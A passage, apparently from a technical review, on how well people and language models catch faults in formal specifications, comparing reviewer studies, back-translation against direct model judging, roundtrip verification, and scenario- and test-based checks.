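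Notation may matter more for writing specifications than Siu and colleagues found it did for reading them. In *Modeling compliance specifications in linear temporal logic*, Czepa, Amiri and colleagues (2019) had 215 participants formalize rules in one of three notations: temporal logic, an event-processing language, or a set of ready-made patterns. The patterns gave the most correct results overall, although more advanced users did about as well with the event-processing language. The formats in the capture-the-flag study all carried the same formula, whereas people using a pattern don't have to assemble the formula themselves.

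### Finding planted bugs in Alloy models

*An Empirical Study Assessing Software Modeling in Alloy* (Mansoor, Bagheri and colleagues, 2023) came closer to a fault-seeding experiment with human reviewers. The researchers gave 30 people three Alloy models, each with an English description, and asked them to make the models match the descriptions. Of the ten bugs planted in the models, three were syntax errors, which Alloy's tool reports by itself, and seven changed the meaning.

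The model of a balanced search tree shows how small the changes were. In such a tree, each item must be larger than everything in its left branch. The altered version compared each item only with the one immediately to its left, so it would not detect a misplaced item deeper in the branch. The difference in depth between certain nodes must also be at least −1 *and* at most 1. Mansoor and colleagues replaced "and" with "or", so the requirement no longer excluded anything, because every number meets at least one of the two conditions.

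Participants got one point for correcting a bug and half a point for changing the right line without correcting it. For the seven bugs that changed the meaning, the 17 novices earned 46% of the points on average, and the 13 more experienced participants earned 81%. For the syntax errors, the figures were 79% and 97%. The experienced group took 49 minutes on average and the novices took 81, but the times varied so much that this difference was not significant.

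These results are better than those of the capture-the-flag study, but the conditions were more favourable. Participants knew that the models needed fixing, and they could run the tool, which displays examples that a model allows and counterexamples to properties it should have. Every model contained bugs, and the score counted only bugs found and corrected, so it doesn't measure the false-alarm rate.

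### Reviewing a machine's work

Reviewers now often receive specifications or explanations written by a machine, and may be inclined to trust them. *Mining Specifications from Documentation Using a Crowd* describes an experiment on this kind of review that predates current language models. In it, 198 online workers checked the output of SpecForge, a program that infers rules about software libraries by observing other programs use them. One true rule, for example, is that a program must create a set before it can get the set's size. For each candidate rule, workers saw the library's documentation and SpecForge's answer, "true" or "false", and said whether they agreed. A majority vote decided the result.

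Sun, Brown and colleagues used the machine's own errors instead of planting faults. Three of them had judged all 1,998 candidate rules beforehand and settled their disagreements by discussion. The error counts below are calculated from the published percentages.

| Library | Candidate rules | Machine's errors | Errors after the workers' vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| HashSet, first group of workers | 1,014 | 30 | 20 |
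| HashSet, second group of workers | 1,014 | 30 | 20 |
| StringTokenizer | 384 | 34 | 25 |
| StackAr | 600 | 9 | 9 |

The vote helped in two libraries, but most of the errors remained or were replaced by new ones. For StackAr, the machine had missed nine true rules and the vote reduced that to three, but the workers also accepted six false ones. Sun, Brown and colleagues report accuracies of 93% to 98%, but answering "false" every time would already give 91% to 94%, because only 6% to 9% of the rules were true.

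They also compared the workers with the three experts and concluded that experts are most useful when they can discuss their disagreements. The comparison can't support this conclusion because the answer key came from the experts' discussion, which therefore scores 100% by definition.

A plain-language explanation might help a reviewer who struggles with the formula. Halili, Spoletini and Grubb (2025), in *Augmenting, Not Replacing*, ran a classroom study in which students learned linear temporal logic and then interpreted formulas with and without descriptions written by a language model. They used what they learned to improve the prompt that produces the descriptions. Kung, Punuru and colleagues (2026), in *Structured Interactions with LLMs to Support LTL*, studied how students use a model's explanations while translating formulas into English. In both studies, students had to say what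 a formula means, which is only part of validation.

Reviewers can become passive even when they set the criteria themselves. *ValiAssist* (2026) examines a different kind of review, in which people check a model's feedback on programming work against their own criteria. With a baseline tool, one participant wrote five criteria, never looked at them again, and kept accepting revisions that broke most of them. With a tool that learned from participants' corrections, the same person made small edits by hand and stayed alert to mismatches. Across all participants, average agreement between approved feedback and the reviewer's own criteria was 0.57 with the baseline and 0.91 with the other tool. Participants didn't report significantly more effort with the second tool, so the difference may have come from what they were doing rather than how hard they worked.

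### What else affects a reviewer's score

Two experiments with the same planted faults could produce quite different detection rates because of who the reviewers were and how the experimenter treated them.

**Expertise** usually helps, but how much varies widely. It made a large difference in the Alloy study. In the capture-the-flag study, familiarity with formal methods correlated with score at only 0.28. The 13 participants most familiar with the subject were very confident, but no more so when they were right than when they were wrong. Hurley and colleagues found no significant effect of expertise, but only seven of their participants rated their familiarity above 3 out of 5. The kind of experience may matter too. According to Siu and colleagues, Vinter found that years of practice predicted accuracy better than type of training did. *A Misconception-Driven Adaptive Tutor for Linear Temporal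 Logic* (Prasad, Greenman and colleagues, 2025) presents a tutor built around known misconceptions, which could reduce some of the errors learners make.

Expertise is hard to measure because experimenters often rely on self-ratings. Mansoor and colleagues collected these ratings after the tasks and used them to place some participants in the experienced group. People who found the tasks easy might have rated themselves higher, which would exaggerate the difference between the groups. Greenman and colleagues didn't ask researchers to rate their expertise. They thought that asking beforehand could lower participants' confidence and that asking afterwards might only measure how well participants felt they had done.

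The tendency to agree has support beyond the capture-the-flag result. Siu and colleagues found a similar pattern when they reanalysed the answers to Greenman and colleagues' questions about particular behaviours. Right answers significantly outnumbered wrong ones in every comparison except one, which involved behaviours that did not satisfy the formula. There were only nine such questions, though, so some of the difference could come from the particular formulas. Hurley and colleagues, however, found no significant difference between valid and invalid specifications. The tendency is therefore probably real but not universal, and it may depend on how experimenters ask the question.

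Siu and colleagues recommend showing reviewers several specifications and asking which one is valid, so that even a reviewer inclined to accept everything has to choose. This gives a cleaner measure of whether people can tell faithful specifications from faulty ones, but real reviewers usually receive just one specification. To predict what they would miss in practice, an experimenter also needs their yes-or-no verdicts on individual specifications, both faithful and faulty.

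The wording of the question can also cause errors. Sun, Brown and colleagues found that in 107 of the 582 wrong answers they examined (18%), the worker had given a correct explanation and then chosen the wrong option. Workers had to agree or disagree with a machine's answer, which was often "false", so "disagree" could mean "true". Asking directly whether the formula matches the requirement would avoid this confusion.

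How often reviewers expect faults could affect how readily they reject a specification. The best-known evidence comes from visual search tasks, such as screening luggage for weapons, in which people tend to miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. None of the experiments on formal specifications described here varied the share of faults, so they don't show how large the effect is for this task. Half of the specifications in the capture-the-flag study were invalid. Siu and colleagues point out that their participants had no prior sense of how often to expect an invalid specification, whereas people who work with a real system would. A reviewer who has just approved fifty specifications in a row may read the next one less suspiciously than a volunteer who often sees faulty ones.

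The order in which people see different versions matters because they get better at a task as they repeat it. Bollin and Rauner-Reithmayer showed students several versions of the same specification, and the median time for one set fell from 34 seconds for the first version to 18.5 for the second and 14.5 for the third. If an experimenter always showed the English version last, it would appear the fastest to read. Mansoor and colleagues varied the order of the models between participants to avoid this problem. Another solution is to give each person only one format. *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces* (2025) did this with 125 students, who looked for planted errors in model-written solutions to school maths problems. Each student reviewed ten solutions, some of them correct, in one of four formats.

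**Fatigue** is harder to isolate. Hurley and colleagues found that a question's position among the ten had no significant effect on accuracy, but improvement from practice could have offset any decline from tiredness. Ten questions are also few compared with a long working document. A clearer sign of strain was that some participants stopped trying. The researchers excluded eight people for this reason, including 4 of the 17 in the control group, whom they identified by an average of less than a minute per question. Such exclusions can make reviewers look more accurate than they would be on a real project, where a tired or bored reviewer still signs off the specification.

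Payment can reward the wrong behaviour. Siu and colleagues paid $5 for taking part, 67 cents for each correct answer and a $25 bonus for the highest score. Leaving the bonus aside, the average participant would have earned about a dollar more by answering "valid" every time. Siu and colleagues suggest trying penalties for wrong answers, because people tend to care more about losses than about equivalent gains.

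Results can depend heavily on checking that paid workers are attentive, as Sun, Brown and colleagues found. In an initial run, workers only had to pass a qualification test, and their accuracy was between 42% and 52%, far below what they would have scored by always agreeing with the machine. In the later runs, the system warned people who finished a task in under a minute, gave them questions with known answers, and withheld payment for contradictory responses. Accuracy rose above 93%. The later runs used different workers and introduced all the checks together, so it isn't clear what made the difference.

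Knowing that there are faults to find probably makes reviewers more alert than they would be at work. Mansoor and colleagues told participants to fix the models, and Siu and colleagues listed two ways of being invalid among the possible answers. Neither study had a comparison group that believed it was doing a routine review, so the size of this effect is unknown. Mansoor and colleagues did withhold the number of bugs, which would have told participants when to stop searching. Reviewers of real specifications don't have that information.

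## Back-translation compared with direct judgement by a model

A language model can review a specification in place of a person, either by judging it directly or by back-translation. In back-translation, one model (the describer) describes the specification in English without seeing the requirement, and a second (the judge) compares that description with the requirement. This requires an extra model call, so it is worth doing only if it improves the verdicts, and published comparisons disagree about whether it does.

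### How a fault can disappear in the description

Take the requirement "every request is eventually granted" and the faulty formula F r → F g, which a system can satisfy by issuing one grant before any request arrives. A describer might write any of these sentences:

- "If there is ever a request, there is a grant at some time, possibly before the request." The judge can still find the fault.
- "Every request is followed by a grant." The describer has silently repaired the formula, so the judge sees two sentences that agree.
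- "Requests and grants keep occurring." This matches neither the formula nor the requirement. The judge may reject it, but for the wrong reason.

Oksanen (2026), in *INVAR-Agri*, calls these outcomes carried, hidden and garbled, and measures how often each occurs. The study covers translated operator manuals for farm machinery, so it is only an analogy for formal specifications. He planted 5,332 errors in translations into 24 languages, for example by changing a number or weakening "must" to "should". A small language model then translated the text back into English, and for most kinds of error he used fixed rules to check whether the error was still visible.

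With the model as released, 81% of the errors were still visible. After Oksanen fine-tuned it on other manuals from the same manufacturer, it scored higher on standard measures of translation quality, but the share of visible errors fell to 65%. For weakened obligations, the carried share fell from 94% to 30% and the hidden share rose from 3% to 62%. In one case, the altered Estonian text said that operators "should" collect used oil, but the fine-tuned model had learned the usual wording of such manuals and restored "must" in its English version.

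The fine-tuned model hid 71% to 73% of the weakened obligations in passages that resembled the training manuals, compared with 37% to 49% in new text. This could matter for formal specifications too. A describer's training data may include a public benchmark, so the describer may have already learned the requirement that the experiment withholds.

Oksanen also trained the same small model as a direct checker, which read the English and the translation together and reported differences. Before training, it flagged 19% of both the planted errors and the unmodified passages, so it was close to guessing. After training, it flagged 91% of the errors and 3% of the unmodified passages. Back-translation was therefore much better than direct checking with the untrained model, but much worse than direct checking with the trained one.

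Back-translation sometimes hides a fault because English doesn't make the relevant distinction. *Faithful Autoformalization of Natural Language Assertions* gives a Java example in which the value at a given index must be the inserted element after an insertion. One candidate formula compares the two values in a way that fails if the value is null, Java's marker for a missing object. The describer wrote that the element at that index "equals the inserted element", and the judge gave this description a perfect score.

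Even when the description reflects the fault, the judge may miss it, as GPT-4 often did with omissions in Clover. When Oksanen tried a model as an alternative judge, it treated most pairs of "must" and "should" as having the same meaning.

### The claimcheck experiment

Amster and colleagues compared back-translation with direct judgement on 3,234 items: 362 Dafny contracts and theorem statements in Lean (1,296), Isabelle (920) and Rocq (656). Of these items, 1,380 are faulty and almost a third are control rewrites.

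Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote the descriptions, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave the verdicts for every method. The plain direct judge received the requirement, the formal text and any context needed to read it, and answered yes or no without instructions about how to reason. The informed direct judge also received a list of the kinds of mismatch to look for and of harmless rewrites, such as merging two postconditions into one. The judge in the back-translation method had the same list, so the informed direct judge is the fairer comparison.

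| Macro recall (%) | Dafny | Lean | Isabelle | Rocq |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain direct judge | 84.0 | 79.7 | 81.5 | 79.6 |
| Informed direct judge | 88.9 | 83.2 | 85.3 | 83.0 |
| Back-translation, judge also sees the formal text | 91.7 | 84.8 | 87.2 | 83.5 |
| Back-translation | 93.1 | 87.9 | 91.3 | 88.0 |

Back-translation beat the plain direct judge by 8.2 to 9.8 points. The list alone accounts for between two fifths and just over half of that gain, leaving 4.2 to 6.0 points.

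An earlier version of the experiment leaked information through the items' identifiers, which named the rule that had produced each item and appeared in the back-translation prompts but not in the direct judge's prompt. Amster and colleagues removed the identifiers and discarded the earlier results. They also changed the tool's prompts, for example by no longer telling the judge to be strict. Because they had already run the tool on an earlier version of the benchmark, some of the remaining gain could come from fitting the prompts to these items.

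### Fewer false alarms, and sometimes fewer faults caught

Macro recall hides a difference between faithful and faulty items. The next table separates them for three of the languages. Any rates and *d*′ values that Amster and colleagues don't print are calculated from the published results.

| Language | Method | Faithful items accepted | Faults caught | *d*′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dafny | Informed direct judge | 86% | 92% | 2.5 |
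| Dafny | Back-translation | 92% | 95% | 3.0 |
| Lean | Informed direct judge | 71% | 96% | 2.3 |
| Lean | Back-translation | 87% | 88% | 2.3 |
| Rocq | Informed direct judge | 67% | 99.5% | 3.0 |
| Rocq | Back-translation | 78% | 98% | 2.9 |

On Lean, back-translation accepted about 107 more faithful statements than the informed direct judge and missed about 50 more faults. The two methods have almost the same *d*′, so under the bell-curve model back-translation was hardly better at telling faulty statements from faithful ones and mainly rejected statements less often. The Rocq results look similar, although *d*′ is uncertain because the informed direct judge missed only one fault and back-translation only four. On Isabelle, back-translation's detection rate for faults was about 3 percentage points lower, and its acceptance rate for faithful statements was about 15 points higher.

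Dafny is the only language in which back-translation improved both rates. Back-translation corrected 24 of the informed direct judge's verdicts there and introduced 9 new errors. If the two methods were equally accurate, a difference at least this large would have a probability of 1.4% under the usual test for paired verdicts. But the test treats the 362 items as independent, and they are versions of only 62 programs, so the evidence is somewhat weaker than the 1.4% suggests.

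Whether the Lean result counts as an improvement depends on how much worse a missed fault is than a false alarm. If 10% of 1,000 specifications were faulty, switching from the informed direct judge to back-translation would avoid about 150 false alarms and miss seven or eight more faults, or one for every 20 false alarms avoided. A team that would rather investigate 20 false alarms than miss one fault would be better off keeping the direct judge.

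These results don't fit well with the usual argument for back-translation, that the requirement anchors a direct judge and biases it towards agreeing. Amster and colleagues cite evidence that model judges can be suggestible, including an experiment by Kapetanovic and colleagues in which showing a judge an earlier score pulled its own grade towards that score, even when the earlier score was uninformative. But the informed direct judge mostly erred by rejecting faithful specifications. The plain direct judge made both kinds of mistake on Dafny, where it rejected 20% of the faithful contracts and missed a quarter of the faults planted in requirements. If anchoring made these judges more likely to agree, something else made them more likely to reject, and in most languages that second effect was larger.

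### What each part of the method contributes

Anchoring is clearer in the describer. When Amster and colleagues gave the describer the requirement, the share of faults caught fell by 6.0 to 8.8 points, while the share of faithful items accepted stayed the same or rose. Macro recall fell by 0.8 to 3.0 points. A describer told that the program should sort a list may describe an incomplete formula as "the output is the sorted input". The judge then compares the requirement with a restatement of it and finds no difference, which is the hidden outcome from the manuals study.

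Another ablation (an experiment that removes one part of a method) took out the description, so the judge had to compare the requirement directly with the formal text, using the same prompt and detailed answer form. Macro recall was 2.8 to 6.0 points lower than when the judge saw both the description and the formal text. It was also lower than the informed direct judge's recall in every language, so the answer form can't explain the advantage of back-translation.

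The third ablation tested whether the judge was identifying the controls by matching them to the list of harmless rewrites, since the controls came from similar rules. Amster and colleagues deleted some rules from the list, including "and true" and "or false" for the theorem languages. Macro recall changed by at most 0.8 points, which is good evidence that the judge wasn't simply relying on such matches.

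The judge performed 1.4 to 4.5 points worse when given the formal text alongside the description. Its acceptance rate fell by 9.9 to 12.0 points for faithful theorem statements and by 2.8 points for faithful Dafny contracts. This is probably because the describer had instructions to leave out structure that carries no meaning, such as a double negation. The judge sees that structure in the formal text and may reject a faithful specification because of it.

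### Stronger judges gain less

Amster and colleagues repeated the comparison with three other judges and kept Claude Haiku 4.5 as the describer. They used the weaker version of back-translation, in which the judge also sees the formal text. The table gives the range of macro recall across the four languages.

| Judge | Plain direct | Informed direct | Back-translation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 91.4–94.8 | 92.2–95.6 | 92.8–96.1 |
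| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 79.6–84.0 | 83.0–88.9 | 83.5–91.7 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 60.7–69.0 | 69.7–84.0 | 82.0–87.6 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 54.7–75.1 | 54.3–80.3 | 77.9–83.8 |

DeepSeek V4 Pro did little better than guessing as a plain direct judge on Lean, and back-translation raised its score by 27.5 points. Its reasoning mode was off, which probably made it a worse direct judge. For Gemini 3.7 Flash, back-translation scored within a point of the informed direct judge in every language.

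Switching to a better judge helped more than adding a describer. In Lean, Isabelle and Rocq, a single direct call to Gemini 3.7 Flash scored higher than the best version of back-translation with Claude Sonnet 4.6. Back-translation was ahead only in Dafny, by 93.1 to 91.4. Amster and colleagues didn't test Gemini as a judge that sees only the description, which was the better arrangement for Claude Sonnet 4.6, so back-translation might still give Gemini a small gain. They also didn't test frontier models such as GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, but the trend suggests that those would gain little from back-translation on this benchmark.

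The description might still be useful to a person who can't read the formula. The evidence from ordinary translation is mixed. Oksanen cites a study of 52 users in which back-translation made them more confident without improving their translations. In another study he cites, people who knew only English decided whether a Spanish translation was good enough to share. Back-translation improved their decisions more than the other kinds of feedback did, and led to less over-reliance than explanations written by a language model.

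### A comparison that favoured the direct judge

*Mathesis* (Yu, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) reports the opposite result from a comparison on problems from China's college entrance examination. Models wrote the Lean statements, and people labelled them faithful or unfaithful. The researchers used DeepSeek-V3 for every role. They also tested their own method, LeanScorer, in which one model splits the requirement into separate conditions and another rates how well the Lean statement expresses each.

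| Method | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct judge | 73% | 100% | 0.85 |
| Back-translation | 93% | 50% | 0.65 |
| LeanScorer | 94% | 89% | 0.92 |

Precision and recall depend on which class counts as positive, and Yu and colleagues don't say which one they used. "Positive" seems to mean faithful when they discuss accepted statements that were wrong, but faulty when they describe low recall as missing inconsistencies.

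If "positive" means faithful, then for every 100 faithful statements the direct judge accepted all 100 and also about 37 faulty ones. Back-translation accepted 50 faithful statements and about 4 faulty ones. The comparison then depends on how many faulty statements there were, which Yu and colleagues don't report:

| Faulty statements per 100 faithful | Direct judge, macro recall | Back-translation, macro recall |
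|---|---|---|
| 37 | 50% | 70% |
| 66 | 72% | 72% |
| 100 | 82% | 73% |

In the first row the direct judge accepts everything, which would give it an F1 of 0.84, almost exactly its published score. If "positive" means faulty, the classes swap and the first row describes a direct judge that rejects everything. The published F1 scores therefore don't establish that the direct judge was better at recognizing faults, but they do show that back-translation got half of one class wrong, which is poor under either reading.

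### Why the results might differ

The judge's strength is an unlikely explanation, because DeepSeek-V3 is older than any model Amster and colleagues used, and in their experiment back-translation helped the weaker judges most. A weak describer could be the problem, because a garbled description of a faithful statement makes the judge reject the statement. Amster and colleagues tried only two describers, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash, and switching between them changed the results by at most 1.1 points. That is little evidence about how a much weaker describer would perform.

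The prompts also differed. In Mathesis, the direct judge had four criteria and an instruction to reason step by step. Neither direct judge in the claimcheck experiment had an instruction to reason. Yu and colleagues don't print a prompt for back-translation, so it isn't clear whether its prompt gave as much guidance.

Another possibility is that back-translation does better on planted faults than on the mistakes models make when they write specifications. A third comparison gives this some support. *Faithful Autoformalization of Natural Language Assertions* tested several methods on model-written Java assertions and reports the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a method scores a randomly chosen correct candidate above a randomly chosen incorrect one. Guessing gives 0.5.

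| Method | AUC |
|---|---|
| Direct judge, with code context | 0.622 |
| Simple back-translation | 0.610 |
| Back-translation compared clause by clause | 0.618 |
| Back-translation compared clause by clause, with code context | 0.659 |

Simple back-translation again did no better than the direct judge, though it also lacked the code context that the direct judge had. Back-translation scored higher only with both that context and a more careful comparison. All four scores are low, and they differ so little that the details of the method seem to matter at least as much as the choice between back-translation and direct judgement.

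Direct judges can perform quite differently on planted and natural errors. Wang and colleagues also tested their judges on ConsistencyCheck, a set of mismatches that experts found in existing benchmarks. Claude Sonnet 4.6, which had caught 84.5% of the planted faults, caught only 49.0% of these natural ones, and its false-alarm rate fell from 22.5% to roughly 2%. Back-translation might correct the model's excess false alarms on the planted set without helping it catch the natural errors it missed. The detection gap was much smaller for GPT-5.2, which caught 89.9% of the planted faults and 87.2% of the natural ones.

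Wang and colleagues didn't run back-translation on either set, but they tested LeanScorer, which got an F1 of only 0.632 on their planted faults. A method's score in one of these studies is therefore a poor guide to its score in another, partly because F1 depends on the mix of items.

Control rewrites explain only part of the gain in the claimcheck experiment. Back-translation raised the share of controls accepted from 64.1–82.2% to 77.4–89.8% across the four languages, but it also raised the share of unedited originals accepted, from 69.7–91.9% to 78.4–95.2%. The controls may still overstate the benefit of back-translation. Adding "and true", "or false" or a double negation produced about 45% of the faithful items in Isabelle and Rocq, and the describer had instructions to discard such clutter. Models that write specifications are unlikely to produce much of it. Mathesis had no controls,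 but it had less need of them because models had written all the statements, so a judge couldn't get the right answer just by noticing an edit.

The faults and the short items in the claimcheck benchmark also limit the comparison. Most of the faults in Isabelle and Rocq are negations that are easy to catch, so the methods could differ there only on faithful items. Every item is a single contract or theorem, short enough for a judge to consider all at once. A longer specification might favour back-translation, because the judge would be spared a lot of notation, or it might favour direct judgement, because a ten-page description is bound to leave things out. Amster and colleagues say that longer material is the main thing they would add before making a stronger claim.

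### Formalizing the description again

The weakest step in back-translation is often the comparison of two English texts. *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair* (Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett, 2026) replaces that comparison with a proof. A model formalizes the requirement, describes the formula in English, and then formalizes the description in a separate call. A solver checks whether the two formulas are equivalent. If they aren't, a model looks for the step that went wrong and tries to repair it.

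The test used 150 rules from Texas traffic law and 77 from Texas wildlife law, with Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2 as the models. Before any repair, the two formulas were equivalent for 45% to 67% of the rules, depending on the model and the set of rules. Repair raised the share to between 79% and 86% when the same model did every step. When Claude diagnosed the errors in GPT-5.2's output, the share reached 91% for the traffic rules and 95% for the wildlife rules.

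To see whether equivalence indicated faithfulness, Amrollahi and colleagues used a small language model to compare each requirement with its description. The model classed the two as unrelated or contradictory 1.4 to 2.5 times as often when the formulas were not equivalent as when they were. Equivalence is therefore some evidence of faithfulness, but about 16% of the rules with equivalent formulas still failed this rough check.

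The solver compares the two formulas with each other, not with the requirement. If the first formula omits a condition, an accurate description of it will omit the condition too, and so will a second formula accurately derived from that description. The solver then finds the formulas equivalent. Better description and formalization therefore make such a fault more likely to go undetected. If an experiment seeded errors in the first formula and translation were perfect, this check would detect none of them. Clover's doc2anno check avoids the problem because its second formalization starts from the requirement.

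## Scenarios, tests and mutation as ways of catching faults

People who misread a formula may still know how the system should behave in a particular case. Scenarios use that knowledge. The reviewer decides whether one concrete behaviour is acceptable, and a program checks whether that decision matches the specification.

### When a scenario exposes a fault

The requirement "every request is eventually granted" should be written as G(r → F g), but the faulty formula F r → F g can be satisfied by a single early grant. Both formulas allow a scenario in which a request is followed by a grant, so a reviewer's correct answer about it can't reveal the fault. Only the intended formula forbids a scenario in which the grant comes at step 1, the request comes at step 2, and nothing happens afterwards. A reviewer who calls this behaviour unacceptable exposes the fault, but one who thinks the early grant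 is good enough misses it.

Let *s* be the probability that the faulty and intended specifications disagree on a scenario, and *a* the probability that the reviewer answers correctly when they do. Then

P(detection) = *s* × *a*.

If *s* is 20% and *a* is 90%, one scenario detects the fault 18% of the time. If the reviewer is equally accurate on faithful specifications, the false-alarm rate is 10%, because any wrong answer conflicts with a faithful specification. The next table extends the example to several scenarios, assuming they are independent.

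| Scenarios | *s* | *a* | Fault detected | False alarm on a faithful specification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 90% | 18% | 10% |
| 5 | 20% | 90% | 63% | 41% |
| 5 | 20% | 98% | 66% | 10% |
| 1 | 80% | 90% | 72% | 10% |

Asking more questions raises both the detection rate and the false-alarm rate. A more accurate reviewer mainly reduces false alarms. One scenario likely to distinguish the two specifications is more useful than five that are unlikely to.

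Real answers are not independent, because a reviewer who misunderstands the requirement will probably get every related scenario wrong. A value of 90% for *a* is also not pessimistic. In Greenman and colleagues' study of temporal logic, about one in eight student answers about particular behaviours showed a misconception, although the students were comparing behaviours with a formula instead of a requirement.

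It is also hard to find a scenario with a high *s*, because nobody has the intended specification to compare with the faulty one.

### Tests written by rival programmers

Codeforces, a website for programming competitions, has many tests that people designed to expose mistakes. After a competitor's program passes the official tests, other competitors can try to break it with their own inputs, called hacks. *Verus-SpecGym* (Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues, 2026) used the official tests and the hacks to check specifications that language models had written in the Verus language for 581 Codeforces problems.

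A specification's precondition and postcondition can each accept too much or too little, so there are four groups of tests, two for inputs and two for outputs. Agarwal and colleagues illustrate these groups with the task of finding the leftmost position of a number in a sorted list, counting from zero and returning −1 if the number is missing.

| Test | Correct verdict | A faulty specification that it exposes |
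|---|---|---|
| Valid input: [10, 20, 20, 20, 30] | accept | requires each item to be strictly larger than the one before |
| Invalid input: [3, 2, 3] | reject | doesn't require the list to be sorted |
| Correct output: −1 when searching the first list for 24 | accept | makes no provision for a missing number |
| Wrong output: 3 when searching the first list for 20 | reject | accepts any position that holds the number |

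Hacks supply tests for all four groups. If the website rejects a hack as an invalid input, the precondition should reject it too. If the input is valid, the precondition should accept it. The attacked program's output on a valid input then serves as an example of a correct or wrong output, depending on the website's verdict. Each problem has 234 tests on average. The evaluator first tries to prove whether the specification accepts or rejects a test. If that fails, it compiles the specification into ordinary code and runs it.

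Of the six models tested, Gemini 3.1 Pro did best, with specifications that passed every test for 77.8% of the problems. GPT-5.3-Codex scored 57.8%, but would have scored 76.6% if only the tests that a specification should accept had counted. So for about 19% of the problems, its specification accepted all the correct behaviour in the tests but also accepted some incorrect behaviour.

Newer models would probably score higher, but the mistakes are still instructive. On a problem that asks for pairs of numbers with no common factor, GPT-5.3-Codex only required that the two numbers not both be even, so its specification accepted 3 and 6. On another problem, Gemini's postcondition was so complicated that it rejected correct answers. Misunderstanding the task doesn't explain most of these failures. Agarwal and colleagues had GPT-5.3-Codex write Python programs for 187 of the problems whose specifications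 it had got wrong, and 153 of the programs were correct.

GPT-5.3-Codex was then given the problem statement and a few tests and asked to judge its own specifications. The faults were mistakes it had made in writing them, not planted ones. It rejected 142 of the 191 specifications that compiled but failed a test, a detection rate of 74%. It also rejected 26 of the 336 that passed every test, a false-alarm rate of 8%. Its macro recall was 83%.

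All 49 misses come with a counterexample, so they are good evidence that the judge overlooks real faults. They don't show that the tests catch more faults overall, because the tests determined which specifications counted as faulty. If the judge had noticed a fault that no test reached, the experiment would have recorded it as a false alarm.

No reviewer has to answer anything in this experiment. The website supplies the correct verdicts, so *a* is close to 1 and detection depends on whether any of the tests separates the faulty specification from the intended one. Agarwal and colleagues calculated how well smaller sets of tests would have done. If a faulty specification passes *P* of the *T* tests in a group, a random sample of *k* tests exposes the fault with probability

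1 − C(*P*, *k*) / C(*T*, *k*),

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* items from *n*. For a specification that fails 3 of 60 tests, a sample of ten exposes the fault 43% of the time and a sample of thirty does so 88% of the time. In most groups, a few dozen tests were nearly always enough to expose a failure that the full set exposed. Postconditions that rejected correct outputs sometimes needed 50 to 75. This calculation says nothing about faults that the full set missed.

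### Tests written by a model

Most projects have no rival programmers to supply hacks. In *Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases*, presented at the FM 2026 conference on formal methods, Cunha and Macedo (2025) investigated whether a language model could write the scenarios from the requirement alone. They gave GPT-5 a small Alloy model and a requirement, and it wrote equal numbers of scenarios that the requirement allows and scenarios that it forbids.

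The faulty specifications were real student mistakes from Alloy4Fun, the teaching website with hidden answers, which Jovanovic and Sullivan also used. The mistakes covered 43 requirements in four models. Cunha and Macedo grouped students' logically equivalent answers, so each mistake counts once, no matter how many students made it.

One requirement is "Only students can be enrolled in courses." GPT-5 wrote a permitted scenario in which the only person taking a course is a student, and a forbidden one in which a professor who isn't a student takes two courses. The forbidden scenario exposes a wrong specification that requires every student to take a course. But neither scenario exposes the most common wrong answer, that no professor takes a course. In the model, a person can be both a professor and a student, so exposing this mistake requires a scenario in which such a person takes a course.

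| Scenarios per requirement | Requirements counted, of 43 | Distinct wrong specifications | Undetected | Average share missed per requirement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 41 | 5,587 | 2,204 | 38.1% |
| 4 | 34 | 4,623 | 814 | 17.0% |
| 6 | 36 | 4,395 | 525 | 9.9% |
| 8 | 35 | 5,129 | 446 | 7.5% |
| 10 | 35 | 4,816 | 348 | 6.4% |

If every pair of scenarios independently missed 38.1% of the faults, five pairs would miss only 0.8%. They actually missed 6.4%, which means that some faults are harder to catch than others and that later scenarios partly repeat earlier ones. Cunha and Macedo found by exhaustive search that, for most requirements, some set of four scenarios would catch every wrong specification in the collection, but finding that set requires knowing the wrong specifications in advance.

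The table measures only separation. GPT-5 labelled its own scenarios as permitted or forbidden, and Cunha and Macedo checked the labels against the hidden answer. They counted a requirement only if all its scenarios were valid, which sets *a* to 1 and guarantees that the correct specification passes. A team without the hidden answer could not discard the invalid scenarios.

GPT-5 rarely mislabelled scenarios, but most of its errors fell on one requirement. In three runs with six scenarios per requirement, 14 of the 774 scenarios contradicted the hidden answer. Nine of these were for the requirement "A professor cannot teach colleagues." In the hidden answer, colleagues are professors who teach a course together, but GPT-5 took the word to mean any other professor, as many students had. Such mislabelled scenarios would count against the correct specification and in favour of the students'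 misreading. That requirement also had 312 distinct wrong specifications, the most of any in its Alloy model. The average accuracy of 98% therefore overstates how much the labels would help with the requirements that people find hardest.

### Traces that separate candidate formulas

Another way to find useful scenarios is to generate several candidate specifications and look for behaviours on which they disagree. *Automating Requirements Formalization* (Mendoza, Mavridou and colleagues, ICSE, 2026) presents ARTEMIS, a tool that does this. It shows traces (behaviours written out step by step) to the user, who accepts or rejects each one.

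ARTEMIS works in three stages:

1. A language model splits the requirement into parts and translates each part into several candidates in a restricted form of English, in which every phrase has a fixed meaning in temporal logic. In an autopilot requirement from Lockheed Martin, for example, "exceeding sensor limits" could become "upon limit", which applies the first time a reading exceeds its limit, or "whenever limit", which applies every time.
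2. The user confirms that the split hasn't lost or added anything.
3. For each part, a solver looks for a trace that about half of the candidates allow. The user's answer eliminates the candidates that disagree with it, and the process repeats until one remains.

An earlier tool, LTLTalk, finds traces that separate the two most likely candidates, and can need up to *n* − 1 traces to choose among *n* candidates. Halving the candidates with each trace takes about log₂ *n* traces, or roughly 10 for a thousand candidates. ARTEMIS also shows traces for one part of the requirement at a time, so each trace involves fewer variables.

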